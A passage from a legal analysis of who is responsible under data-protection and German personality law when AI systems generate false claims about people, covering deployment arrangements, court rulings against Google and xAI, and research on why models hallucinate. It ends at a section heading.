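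Nolte and colleagues go further and argue that some models are themselves personal data. In their view, it does not matter that nobody can read a name in the weights, because a JPEG file can contain a portrait even though it is unreadable without software. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears often. If a model contains personal data, downloading, storing, sharing and fine-tuning it all count as processing.

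They illustrate this with GPT-J, an open model that completed a sentence about the last name of the US president with "Trump". They used an editing technique to change that fact in the weights. The edited model gave the new answer to the test question and still answered an unrelated question as before, but it reverted to the old fact when asked a related question. The experiment suggests that a model can hold a fact about a person and that the fact is difficult to remove. But it involved one of the most frequently mentioned people in the world, so it is poor evidence that a model contains anything about a bookkeeper with no public profile.

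The Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal takes a middle position in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). He thinks whether a model contains personal data depends on whether its particular users are reasonably likely to write a prompt that leads it to generate such data, and whether they could identify the person concerned. Their interest in doing so counts as well as their ability. The same model may therefore contain personal data for one user and none for another. The CJEU's later ruling in *EDPS v SRB* partly supports this relative approach.

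Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports that in a recent UK case, *DSG Retail Ltd v Information Commissioner*, the Court of Appeal used the controller's position, not an attacker's, to judge whether people were identifiable. A UK developer that could link its model's content to people would therefore find it harder to argue that the weights are anonymous because outsiders could not make that link.

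Rosenthal also notes that output can contain personal data that was never in the model. If no statement is more probable, the model may produce a more or less random one, much as a program that combines random names and dates would. The dispute can therefore settle only part of the question about Ana Berg's conviction, because someone must be the controller of the displayed sentence whether the model invented the conviction or its weights contain a trace of another woman's.

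### Checking where a model came from

The EDPB also expects a business that deploys someone else's model as a controller to assess appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The business should consider, for example, the source of the training data and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make its later use unlawful.

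Rosenthal of VISCHER takes a similar view. He argues that a business that deploys a model is responsible for an earlier breach only if the breach continues in personal data that the business itself processes, not merely because it uses the model.

The agency would find the check hard to perform, because it depends on the developer for information about the training data and an official finding may not exist. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without documenting a legal basis, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), the EDPB has since published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which may give deployers a firmer standard for judging developers. Even if the check found no problem, the agency would learn little about whether the model makes false claims, because a model trained on lawfully collected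 data can invent a criminal conviction just as easily.

### Four ways to build the assistant

The agency could obtain the model in several ways, and each gives the two companies different powers over the sentence about Ana Berg:

| Set-up | Who runs the model | Who can change its weights | Who writes the assistant's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Developer | Developer | Agency |
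| API with fine-tuning | Developer | Developer, partly guided by the agency's examples | Agency |
| Downloaded open weights | Agency | Agency, in its own copy | Agency |
| Product under the developer's brand | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer |

In all four cases, the recruiter normally acts for the agency and is not a separate controller. The search supplier's position depends on how the assistant finds and uses web pages, regardless of which company runs the model.

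#### A hosted API

The agency is certainly a controller here. It decided to assess Ana Berg, sent her details to the model, asked for concerns and used the answer. Its best defence is that it had no influence over the invented part, but the CJEU held Russmedia responsible for publishing an advert that its user had written, and the Belgian official journal responsible for publishing a notary's text that it could not change.

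The case against the developer is that it trained the model, designed its behaviour (including how readily it guesses) for its own commercial reasons, and runs the computation that produces the sentence. The developer's best reply is that only the agency wanted to know anything about Ana Berg, and the developer's servers would have handled a request for a soup recipe in the same way. Rosenthal's analysis helps the developer somewhat, because he regards a company that hosts a model for customers as usually their processor. But his main example is a cloud provider that stores a model for several businesses, and such a provider may not have trained the model or chosen its defaults.

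Under the ICO's approach, joint control of the generated sentence is the more likely result in the UK. In the EU, the outcome depends on whether selling a general-purpose model gives the developer a purpose of its own in each answer, which the CJEU has not decided. The details of the service could also affect the outcome. A developer looks more like a processor if it gives customers real control over how the model treats questions about people, explains its training and deletes the conversations, and more like a controller if it offers a single fixed behaviour and discloses little.

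The developer would need its own legal basis to train its next model on the agency's conversations. In November 2026, Belgium's APD required a chatbot app to get explicit consent before training on its users' sensitive conversations, but allowed it to train on ordinary ones, partly because users can expect such training. Ana Berg is not a user and has no such expectation.

#### An API with the agency's fine-tuning

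The agency might send the developer several thousand past applications, with its recruiters' notes, so that the model learns to assess applicants in the house style. The ICO worked through a similar scenario stage by stage:

| Stage | Roles in the ICO's scenario |
|---|---|
| The customer sends its own data for fine-tuning | The customer is the controller. The developer is most likely a processor, if the customer can verify its guarantees |
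| The developer fine-tunes the model with those data | The developer is a processor if the customer has meaningful control over the main decisions. Otherwise they are joint controllers |
| The fine-tuned model generates answers on the developer's cloud | The same two alternatives apply |
| The developer uses data entered into the fine-tuned model to train its general model | The developer is a separate controller. If it had been a processor, it first needs the customer's agreement to the transfer |

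The more the agency shapes the model, the stronger the developer's claim to be a processor. That makes sense if the agency's training examples caused the problem. Suppose its recruiters had always recorded at least one concern about each applicant. The model could learn to produce a concern about every applicant, even those who gave no cause for one, and the agency would have real influence over the resulting false claims.

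But fine-tuning may have changed only the tone and layout of the summaries. In that case the tendency to guess comes from the developer's original training, and the agency's few thousand examples should not relieve the developer of responsibility for it. The ICO asked companies for evidence on whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In Ana Berg's case, the two companies could test this by running her application many times through the original and fine-tuned models and comparing how often a conviction appears. If the developer does not offer the agency the original version, only the developer can easily run this test.

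How much control counts as "meaningful" remains unsettled. A customer that chooses the examples but accepts the developer's method, safety filters and base model has made only some of the important decisions. The ICO's fallback is joint control where the two companies' purposes and means are "inextricably linked in terms of the outcome". A single sentence that mixes the agency's style with the developer's invention seems to fit that description.

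#### Downloaded open weights

If the agency downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, it is very probably the controller for the sentence about Ana Berg, and perhaps the only one. The developer does not receive her name, does not compute the answer and may not know that the agency exists. The ICO considers that businesses that adopt and modify such models using their own computing resources are likely to be separate controllers.

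The dispute over whether weights contain personal data matters most here because the developer's remaining role is to publish them. If they do contain personal data, the ICO treats publication as processing that must be lawful, fair and transparent. It warns that publication is irreversible and that later users may remove security measures. It says a developer that can't remove or anonymise the data should limit the risk through "structured access", meaning technical and organisational controls suited to the type of release. Where a developer sells a copy of its model, the ICO says only that the developer "could be" a controller for that step, depending on the risk that someone could identify people from the model. On the Hamburg authority's view, by contrast, no personal data is transferred.

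Ana Berg has a weak claim against the developer on either view. If the model held no information about her and invented the conviction, the developer disclosed no data about her when it published the weights. Her best argument is that the developer released a system it knew would invent facts about people, and that nobody can now withdraw it. The GDPR's preamble encourages product makers to take data protection into account, but imposes no duty on those that aren't controllers. Rosenthal accepts that a developer could be liable for what a later controller does with its model, but only on the basis that it handed the model over. He doesn't think that training a model properly is enough to make the developer responsible when a customer relies on erroneous output without checking it.

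The agency is responsible for more in this set-up, but it can also fine-tune the model again, edit its weights or replace it. The GPT-J experiment suggests that editing may suppress a claim in one wording and leave it in another, so a filter on the assistant's output might protect Ana Berg sooner. When the ICO consulted on people's rights, developers and industry recommended such filters for correction and erasure generally. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* reports that they considered retraining impractical or impossible, and that one large developer wanted deployers to take the main responsibility for people's rights. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer cannot respect those rights. The developer's proposal is reasonable when the deployer holds the weights, but less so for a hosted API, where only the developer could change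 the model.

#### A product under the developer's own brand

The agency might instead subscribe to a finished recruitment assistant that the developer sells under its own name. The developer then chooses the standing instructions, the search settings, the layout of the summary and perhaps the heading "Concerns". It has designed the product to assess people, so it can no longer claim to be indifferent to what the model is used for. Like SCHUFA, it knows that its customers will use the result to decide whom to deal with. Of the four set-ups, this one gives the developer the clearest influence over the model's output about Ana Berg.

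The agency is still a controller, because it chose to use the product on its own applicants. The developer can still argue that it is only a processor, since plenty of companies sell standard payroll or personnel software without becoming controllers of the employees' data. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, a processor may offer a service it has defined in advance, provided that the customer receives a detailed description and makes the final decision to approve how the processing works. A court would have to decide whether an agency can approve, in any real sense, a method of assessment that neither company can fully explain. If the agency cannot, the two companies are better described as joint controllers.

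The answer is simpler if the recruiter pastes the CV into the developer's public chatbot through a personal account, which the agency's business terms do not cover. The developer is then in much the same position as OpenAI in the ChatGPT complaints, and the agency would need a legal basis for giving Ana Berg's CV to another controller.

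## AI answers built on search results: Google, Copilot and Grok

A recruiter could search for Ana Berg on Google instead of asking the agency's assistant. Google often shows an AI-written answer above its links. It finds the pages, runs the model and publishes the text itself, so there is no separate developer or deployer to share the responsibility. Since 2025, German courts have issued several orders about AI answers under personality law, which protects the reputation of people and companies. These orders are therefore only indirect evidence of who the controller is under the GDPR.

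### How a system answers from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first looks up documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A guidance paper by Germany's data protection authorities, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), describes the steps for an organisation that searches its own files:

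1. The operator cuts its documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the operator stores passages and vectors in a database.
2. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
3. A search function called the retriever picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, on the assumption that a small distance means a similar meaning.
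4. The system adds these passages to the question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer. It may also display links to the sources.

A web search engine can use its existing index and ranking to find pages, and the model then writes an answer from passages in them. The passages affect only that answer and do not change the model's weights. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court's ruling on AI answers about imitation perfumes, says that Google's AI features write a new answer from retrieved pages for each query. Two people who ask the same question may therefore read different claims.

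The system can confuse one person with another at several points. A retriever that matches text by meaning does not check identities, so a query that combines a surgeon's name with the word "suspended" may return an article about someone else's suspension. If the operator cuts documents into passages of fixed length, a passage may begin just after the sentence that names the person, so the model cannot tell whom it is about. The model then combines all the passages into one answer about the person in the question and may attribute every fact to that person.

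The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that the model may connect personal data in the retrieved passages with personal data from its training, and that readers may not be able to tell from the answer that it has done so. Some models also tend to repeat what they learned in training when the passages contradict it. A link next to a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the linked page supports the sentence.

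### The Munich publishers

In January 2026, Google searches for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced false accusations in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's links. Google's autocomplete suggested the word after the shop's name. The overviews stated that the shop was known for dubious practices, or that there were signs of them. They linked the publisher and its subsidiary to unrelated companies, and described subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered letters. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about another business, which mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

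The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, and referred them to an online form, which they then filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

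On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I granted the publishers most of the interim injunction they wanted (LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26). Google may not repeat the listed claims, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000.

#### Why the text was Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an infringement and someone who contributes to another person's infringement. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that courts have long treated conventional search engines as contributors. Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act only after specific notice of an obvious infringement. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews, because they merely displayed other people's information.

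The Munich court held Google directly liable instead. It found that the overviews reworded the search results and arranged them in an order that none of the linked pages used. They opened with a yes, listed the features of the supposed scam and then advised readers what to do. More importantly, no linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court attributed these statements to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

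The missing connection is the stronger reason, because it shows that the accusation did not exist until Google's system wrote it. If new wording and structure were enough, Google would also be directly liable for a faithful summary of someone else's false article. The court came close to saying that it would be. When Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about the publishers, the court replied that Google had turned such complaints into its own statements. It added that Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true, and that reviews by unknown users did not show this. By that reasoning, Google could be liable for an overview that repeated a former colleague's false blog post about Ana Berg.

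The judges also explained why the lenient rule for search engines did not suit AI overviews. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot investigate what they wrote. But Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. People also need search results to find their way around the internet, but can manage without AI summaries. A narrow duty would also have left a gap in the publishers' protection, because they could not sue the operators of the linked pages over an accusation those pages did not contain.

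Google could not rely on the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act either, because it did more than store other people's content. The court considered that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources.

#### "Users can check the links"

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it by opening the links. The court answered that the author of a false statement remains liable even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense by itself and did not warn that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful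 if everyone had to check every link behind it.

Checking an AI answer against its sources is also harder than Google suggested. A user who opened the law firm's warning would have found genuine complaints against a real company. They would have had to notice that the article never mentioned the publishers to catch the error.

#### The appeal

Google announced in June that it would appeal (Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026)), and no appeal ruling is public yet. It maintains that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could withdraw AI Overviews from Germany if it loses, while a chatbot company would have to withdraw its whole service. That seems too pessimistic in this case, because the order prohibits particular claims about two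 companies, and Google's system had stopped producing them before the judgment. The court still issued the order because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that the claims would return.

The Berlin perfume case does not contradict the Munich ruling. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), both courts had to consider when an AI answer counts as the operator's own statement. But the Berlin claimant, who lost, relied on trade mark and competition law and did not complain of a false accusation. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that the competition claims failed because the parties were not competitors.

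### The Aachen doctor

Until the end of June 2026, the claimant in Aachen was a professor and chief physician at a university hospital. On 28 August, a colleague told him about an answer that appeared when someone entered his name with the word *Freistellung* (release from duties) in Google's AI Mode, a separate part of the search engine that writes longer answers. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the answer stated that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and settled for a six-figure sum.

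All of this concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources did not name the doctor. The system may have conflated the two men because they shared a profession and an employer, so the articles would have closely matched the query except for the name.

Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, gives the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
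|---|---|
| 28 August | The doctor learns of the answer and asks Google in writing to delete it, explaining the mix-up. Google says it will take no action |
| 15 September | His lawyer sends a formal warning, again without success. A further search produces similar texts |
| 24 September | Aachen Regional Court prohibits three versions of the text (case 8 O 268/26) |

The court issued the order without hearing Google first, as Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches* reports. The doctor had supported his case with a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal proceedings had been against someone else.

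They thought Google could easily have checked the claim by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which in their view would have concluded that the statements were false. That may be true here, but it is a poor general method because a language model may also accept an objection that is wrong. Someone with a real conviction could then have mention of it removed by denying it. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court described, is more reliable, and it would have been enough in Aachen because the linked articles did not name the doctor.

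The Aachen court adopted the Munich court's view that such answers are new statements for which Google is responsible because it provides the AI. But it also relied on Google's refusal to act even though the doctor had reported the error twice. It held Google liable as a *Störer*, a term that covers both those who infringe directly and those who contribute to an infringement. Löffel Abrar summarises the result as making Google liable for a false AI statement if it fails to remedy it after a specific complaint. On that reading, the order is narrower than the Munich judgment and closer to the existing rule for search engines, although it does not seem to require that the error be obvious.

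The difference matters to people who never see the false answer about them. Under the Munich reasoning, Google is liable for its own statement even if nobody has complained, although the court remarked that a duty to check might begin when Google is notified. Someone relying on Aachen alone might have to complain first, which Ana Berg could not do.

The doctor obtained his order less than four weeks after he discovered the text, while complaints to data protection authorities about ChatGPT have been pending for more than two years. A lawyer advising a German claimant would therefore probably start with personality law.

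### The court reporter and Copilot

Martin Bernklau, a journalist from the Tübingen area in southern Germany, had covered criminal trials for many years. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web, about himself. According to German press reports, Copilot described him as the offender in cases he had written about, including a child abuse case. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* appears to refer to the same incident, although it names ChatGPT as the chatbot. It explains that the system had confused the reporter with the subjects of his articles.

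Bernklau's articles could be accurate and still cause this error. His name appeared repeatedly next to descriptions of crimes because he had written the articles, and a system that splits articles into passages may confuse the author with the accused.

The Bavarian authority that supervises private companies, the BayLDA, contacted Microsoft, which has its German headquarters in Munich. According to press reports, Microsoft then blocked the false answers, but they reappeared within days. No formal decision has become public on whether Microsoft was the controller or had breached the accuracy principle. The DPC would probably have made such a decision, because Microsoft's main EU establishment is in Ireland. The public prosecutor in Tübingen reportedly declined to open a case because no human had made the statements.

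The usual remedies would have served Bernklau badly. Delisting the articles would have removed the sources of the false answers from searches for his name, but it would also have removed much of his published work. Blocking every answer about him would have had a similar effect. He needed Microsoft to make the system recognise him as the articles' author.

### Grok's post about Campact

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public posts on X. In 2025 its account, @grok, falsely stated that the German campaign association Campact received public money. On 23 September 2025, Hamburg Regional Court granted Campact an interim injunction prohibiting xAI from spreading the claim through the account (LG Hamburg (2025), case 324 O 461/25).

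The order was against the model company. But heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes xAI as the operator of both X and Grok, so the case doesn't show which company would have been responsible if the two had been separately owned. A model company that publishes through its own account would be in a similar position to any other author. The platform would be closer to the marketplace in *Russmedia*, which was responsible under the GDPR for a stranger's advert.

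The Hamburg court accepted jurisdiction over a foreign company because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany could use X and Grok. An English-language answer about a German might therefore be harder to challenge there.

### What these orders show about controllers

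The GDPR protects only living people, so it did not cover the Munich publishers or Campact. Google nevertheless told the Munich court that it was not the controller, because it only displayed other people's information automatically. The court did not have to answer that argument, but the CJEU had rejected much the same one in *Google Spain*.

Several of the courts' findings would be useful evidence in a data protection case, although the legal tests differ:

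| Finding under personality law | Value as evidence of control under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Only Google can influence whether it offers the AI and how its algorithms work | High: it suggests that Google determines the means |
| AI Overviews are mainly part of Google's business activity | High: it suggests that Google has a purpose of its own |
| The text contains statements that no linked page makes | High: writing the text is a separate operation from publishing or listing the pages |
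| Google can compare its text with the sources | None for control, but it identifies a reasonable step under the accuracy principle |
| An average reader takes the text for Google's own statement | Low: control depends on who made the decisions, whatever readers assume |
| Someone who contributes to an infringement can be liable without fault | Low: a contributor need not determine any purpose or means |

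The Munich judges made the second finding when they weighed Google's freedom of expression. They gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions, which therefore expressed nobody's convictions, and because Google offered the feature mainly for commercial purposes. That commercial purpose can hardly help Google under the GDPR, where a commercial interest in the processing helps make a company a controller.

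These orders don't show how to divide responsibility between companies. Google and xAI each ran the model and published the answer, so the courts had no reason to ask what duties a separate developer or search supplier would have. A court could hold a recruitment agency liable for repeating an accusation against Ana Berg without deciding whether the model's developer was a joint controller.

An injunction stops a company from repeating particular claims, but it does not reveal where those claims came from. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the doctor in Aachen could also have asked Google for any available information about the source of the data. If Google had kept the passages its system retrieved, they might have shown whether the retriever or the model caused the error.

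It is also uncertain whether German personality law applies to individuals such as the doctor. The Munich court remarked that the GDPR in principle takes precedence over national law, and it applied German law after finding that the claimants were not natural persons. Because the doctor is a natural person, Google could argue on appeal that he should have relied on the GDPR's right to erasure instead. Winning that argument might not help Google much, because a court would then have to decide whether Google was the controller for the false claim that he had been convicted.

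### The German authorities' guidance on retrieval

The Datenschutzkonferenz published its guidance on 17 October 2025 for companies and public bodies that use RAG or plan to (Datenschutzkonferenz (2025)). The guidance assumes that one controller runs the whole system on its own premises. It notes only that further questions may arise if several operators divide the parts between them as processors or joint controllers, and it doesn't cover systems that retrieve information through an API. It is therefore most useful for a company that searches its own files, and gives little help with dividing duties between the agency, its search supplier and the model's developer.

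It is more specific about accuracy. Datenschutzkonferenz accepts that good source documents can reduce false statements about people, because the model has less need to fill gaps from its weights. But the authorities do not think retrieval can prevent such statements completely. They expect the controller to:

- check regularly that its documents are up to date and complete;
- cut them, as far as possible, into passages that make sense by themselves;
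- choose an embedding model that suits the language of the documents;
- consider instructing the language model to answer only from the sources.

A controller that uses outside sources must sufficiently check that it may lawfully use the data and that the data and the resulting answers are accurate. The authorities say that a web search does not normally meet these requirements.

Read strictly, this position would rule out an assistant that looks up job applicants on the open web, since the agency can't check millions of pages in advance. The authorities do not explain whether checking the few pages behind a particular answer would be enough. The position is much stricter than *TU and RE*, in which the CJEU did not require a search engine to investigate whether an article was true. One justification for the difference is that a list of links lets readers judge each source separately, while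 an answer written from several pages can hide the differences between them.

According to the guidance, people's rights to access, correction and erasure can generally be met for the prompt, the answer, the source documents and the database, but how to meet them for the model itself is largely unsolved. How much retrieval helps Ana Berg therefore depends on where the false claim that she was convicted came from. The operator can correct or delete a document that contains the claim, but this won't remove it if the model added it from its weights.

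### A supplier that returns only documents

A search supplier that sends pages or extracts to the agency's assistant is probably the controller for its own index. If it uses the agency's query, such as "Ana Berg fraud", only to find results for the agency, it may be a processor for that query. It would be a controller for that query if it kept it to improve its ranking for other customers.

If the model merges two accurate pages about different women, the supplier should not normally be responsible, because it did not write the combined claim and may never see it. The Munich court reasoned that the linked websites could not be liable for a statement they had not made, and the same reasoning favours a supplier that only delivered their pages. Under the German authorities' approach, the agency has the duty to check the outside sources and the answers drawn from them, because it connects those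 sources to its AI system.

The supplier's position is weaker if it chooses the extracts. For example, if it cuts off a report of a fraud trial before the line saying that Ana Berg was only a witness, it has decided which context the model receives. In *TU and RE* the CJEU assessed Google's thumbnails separately from the article they came from, and a court could judge a misleading extract in the same way. The supplier could reduce the risk by sending longer extracts with the page's title, date and author, which would also help a model to distinguish a reporter from a defendant.

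### A supplier that writes the answer

Some suppliers return a finished paragraph with links. A supplier that offers this to the public is in the same position as Google in the Munich case. It is very probably the controller of the text, because it chooses the sources, the model and the writing instructions for its own business.

If the supplier sells the paragraph to the agency, it can argue, as a developer can, that it is only a processor carrying out the agency's request. But the supplier has the query, the retrieved passages and the finished text, so it can check whether a passage names Ana Berg and reports her conviction. The Munich judges considered that kind of comparison feasible. The agency may receive only the paragraph and a few links, which makes it hard for the agency to give meaningful instructions about accuracy. The supplier's ability to check does not by itself make it a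 controller, since a processor may also have technical abilities that its customer lacks. But if the supplier also has a purpose of its own, the agency's difficulty in giving instructions is an argument for joint control.

The agency's assistant could also introduce an error if it rewrites the paragraph. The supplier might correctly state that one Ana Berg has a conviction and another works as a bookkeeper, and the assistant might then merge them into one person. Someone would have to keep both versions of the text to establish which company's model made the error.

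### A company that searches its own files

If the agency's assistant searches only the agency's archive of old applications, the agency is the controller of the documents, the database and the answers, and it cannot say that a search engine selected the material. It may share responsibility with a developer that runs the model for it. If it runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it would be close to the German authorities' standard scenario and would probably be responsible alone.

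The archive could contain a file on another Ana Berg, with a recruiter's note about a fraud conviction. The agency can prevent a mix-up by giving each applicant a number and letting the retriever search only the files with that number. It can also delete old applications it no longer needs, provided it removes their passages and vectors from the database along with the original documents. BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, advice for Bavarian public bodies, notes that a separate document store makes the sources easier to change or replace.

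The agency is limited in how it may use even its own files. People sent their applications for a particular job, and the German authorities expect a controller to check whether preparing documents for a language model still serves the original purpose. The agency should check this before it loads ten years of applications into the database.

A closed archive also makes invented claims easier to catch. If the assistant is supposed to take every fact from the applicant's file, the agency can use a second program to search the file for a passage supporting each sentence, and withhold any sentence about a conviction that lacks one.

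## How the assignment of duties changes what companies do about false claims

A program that looks for a passage to support each sentence costs money to build and run. The agency is more likely to pay for it if it would otherwise have to compensate people like Ana Berg. The developer faces a similar choice about how to train its model. The law can therefore reduce false claims by making a company pay for them, provided that the company is able to prevent or correct them.

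### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three chatbots, including ChatGPT, for the title of his dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training.

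In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that the model can learn. To write only true sentences about birthdays, it would have to tell true dates from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false sentences it writes is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge such dates, if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Such errors are much more likely for a bookkeeper mentioned on two or three web pages than for a head of state.

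In the second stage, developers reward the model for good answers, which should reduce these errors. But they usually compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a birthday can expect 0.3 points if it guesses and none if it says "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way, and a developer that trains its model to do well on them teaches it to guess.

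"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each question how sure the model must be, and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then be worth 0.3 − (0.7 × 9), or minus 6 points, so the model would do better to decline. The paper considers it impractical to match the penalty to the harm an error might cause, because that depends on the use and the users. This is a fair point about public tests, but a company that sells a recruitment product knows the use and could demand far more certainty for an accusation of fraud than for a birthday.

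According to this explanation, tests used across the industry are much of the reason models guess. But each developer decides what to reward in its own training, so it shares responsibility for its model's tendency to guess.

### What a developer can do

Some remedies are available only to the company that holds the model's weights, and others to any company that handles the answer:

| Remedy | Who can use it | Main side effect |
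|---|---|---|
| Train the model to admit that it doesn't know | The developer, or an agency that runs its own copy | The model also withholds some correct answers |
| Edit the weights, or train the model to "unlearn" a claim | The same companies | Related facts may change too |
| Filter answers or block a name | The developer in its own service, the agency in its assistant | Lawful answers disappear |
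| Match answers to sources | The agency, or a search supplier that writes answers | Each answer takes longer and costs more |
| Handle complaints | Any company that generates, shows or stores the answer | People who never learn of the claim get no help |

Training a model to decline has a large effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It therefore answered at most 48% wrongly. An older model, o4-mini, declined 1% and answered 75% wrongly, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

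Models that decline to guess can still give nearly as many useful answers. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real ChatGPT questions, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims and the older o3 in 12.7%. The newer model also made slightly fewer correct claims per answer, 7.2 compared with 7.7. The two models differ in many ways, so declining to guess may explain only part of either change.

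Figures about people in particular are scarcer. PersonQA is an OpenAI test made up of questions about people and publicly available facts. The 2025 model card gives these results for models that could not search the web:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The first two are open models that an agency could download and run itself, but without a search tool they would be a poor choice for describing job applicants.

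Hallucination rates are much lower with web search. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows 0.6% to 5.7% for five models on three tests, one of which, FActScore, uses biographies. These rates are not directly comparable with PersonQA's, because long answers contain many easy claims. Both also skew towards people with a public record that a tester can check, and Ana Berg has no such record.

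More recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, report progress but give no separate error rate for claims about people. OpenAI's August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult questions. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports another substantial drop in errors. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong.

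Leading developers' models also differ greatly in how often they guess. In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the models guessed, instead of declining, on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. The test covers general knowledge, not people in particular, but such a wide gap between competitors suggests that the rate depends partly on what each developer chooses to reward. A court could treat that choice as influence over the means of processing.

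Changing a model's weights to correct claims about one person is less promising. An edited fact can return when the model is asked a different question, as happened in the GPT-J experiment. A model that invented Ana Berg's conviction may also have no stored claim to edit or unlearn.

### What the agency and its search supplier can do

The agency cannot change a hosted model, but it can give the model better material and check its output. The Decoder describes a test in which web search cut the rate of invented claims for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, from about 60% to about 30%. The test used three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Many errors remain because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, a model that learned to guess will still guess when the search finds no clear answer.

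Tools that tie each statement to a cited passage may make fewer unsupported claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue (2025)* compared three tools that answered questions from the same documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites its sources explicitly, made unsupported claims in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. There were only 40 answers in total, so part of the difference could be chance.

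A citation does not show which Ana Berg a page is about. *Wrong with Confidence (2026)* tested models on questions that did not specify the person or thing they were about. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time. They first stated their assumptions or pointed out what was missing in only 27 of 471 such answers. The agency cannot catch these guesses by looking for cautious wording, because 75% of all wrong answers contained no hedge. It would have to compare the town, age and employers on the page with those on the CV.

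One AI system can also check another's answers. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models about his own life and then had other models look for the errors he had identified. The best checkers scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. But Monperrus knew the facts of his life, whereas the agency uses the assistant because it doesn't know the facts about Ana Berg. In her case, a filter could withhold any statement about a crime unless a recruiter confirms it from an official document.

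Complaints can improve later models as well as correct single answers. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported factual errors, and found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to repeat those errors. These reports come from ChatGPT users, though, and a recruiter who believes the claim about Ana Berg has no reason to report it.

### Who would pay for a fix: an example

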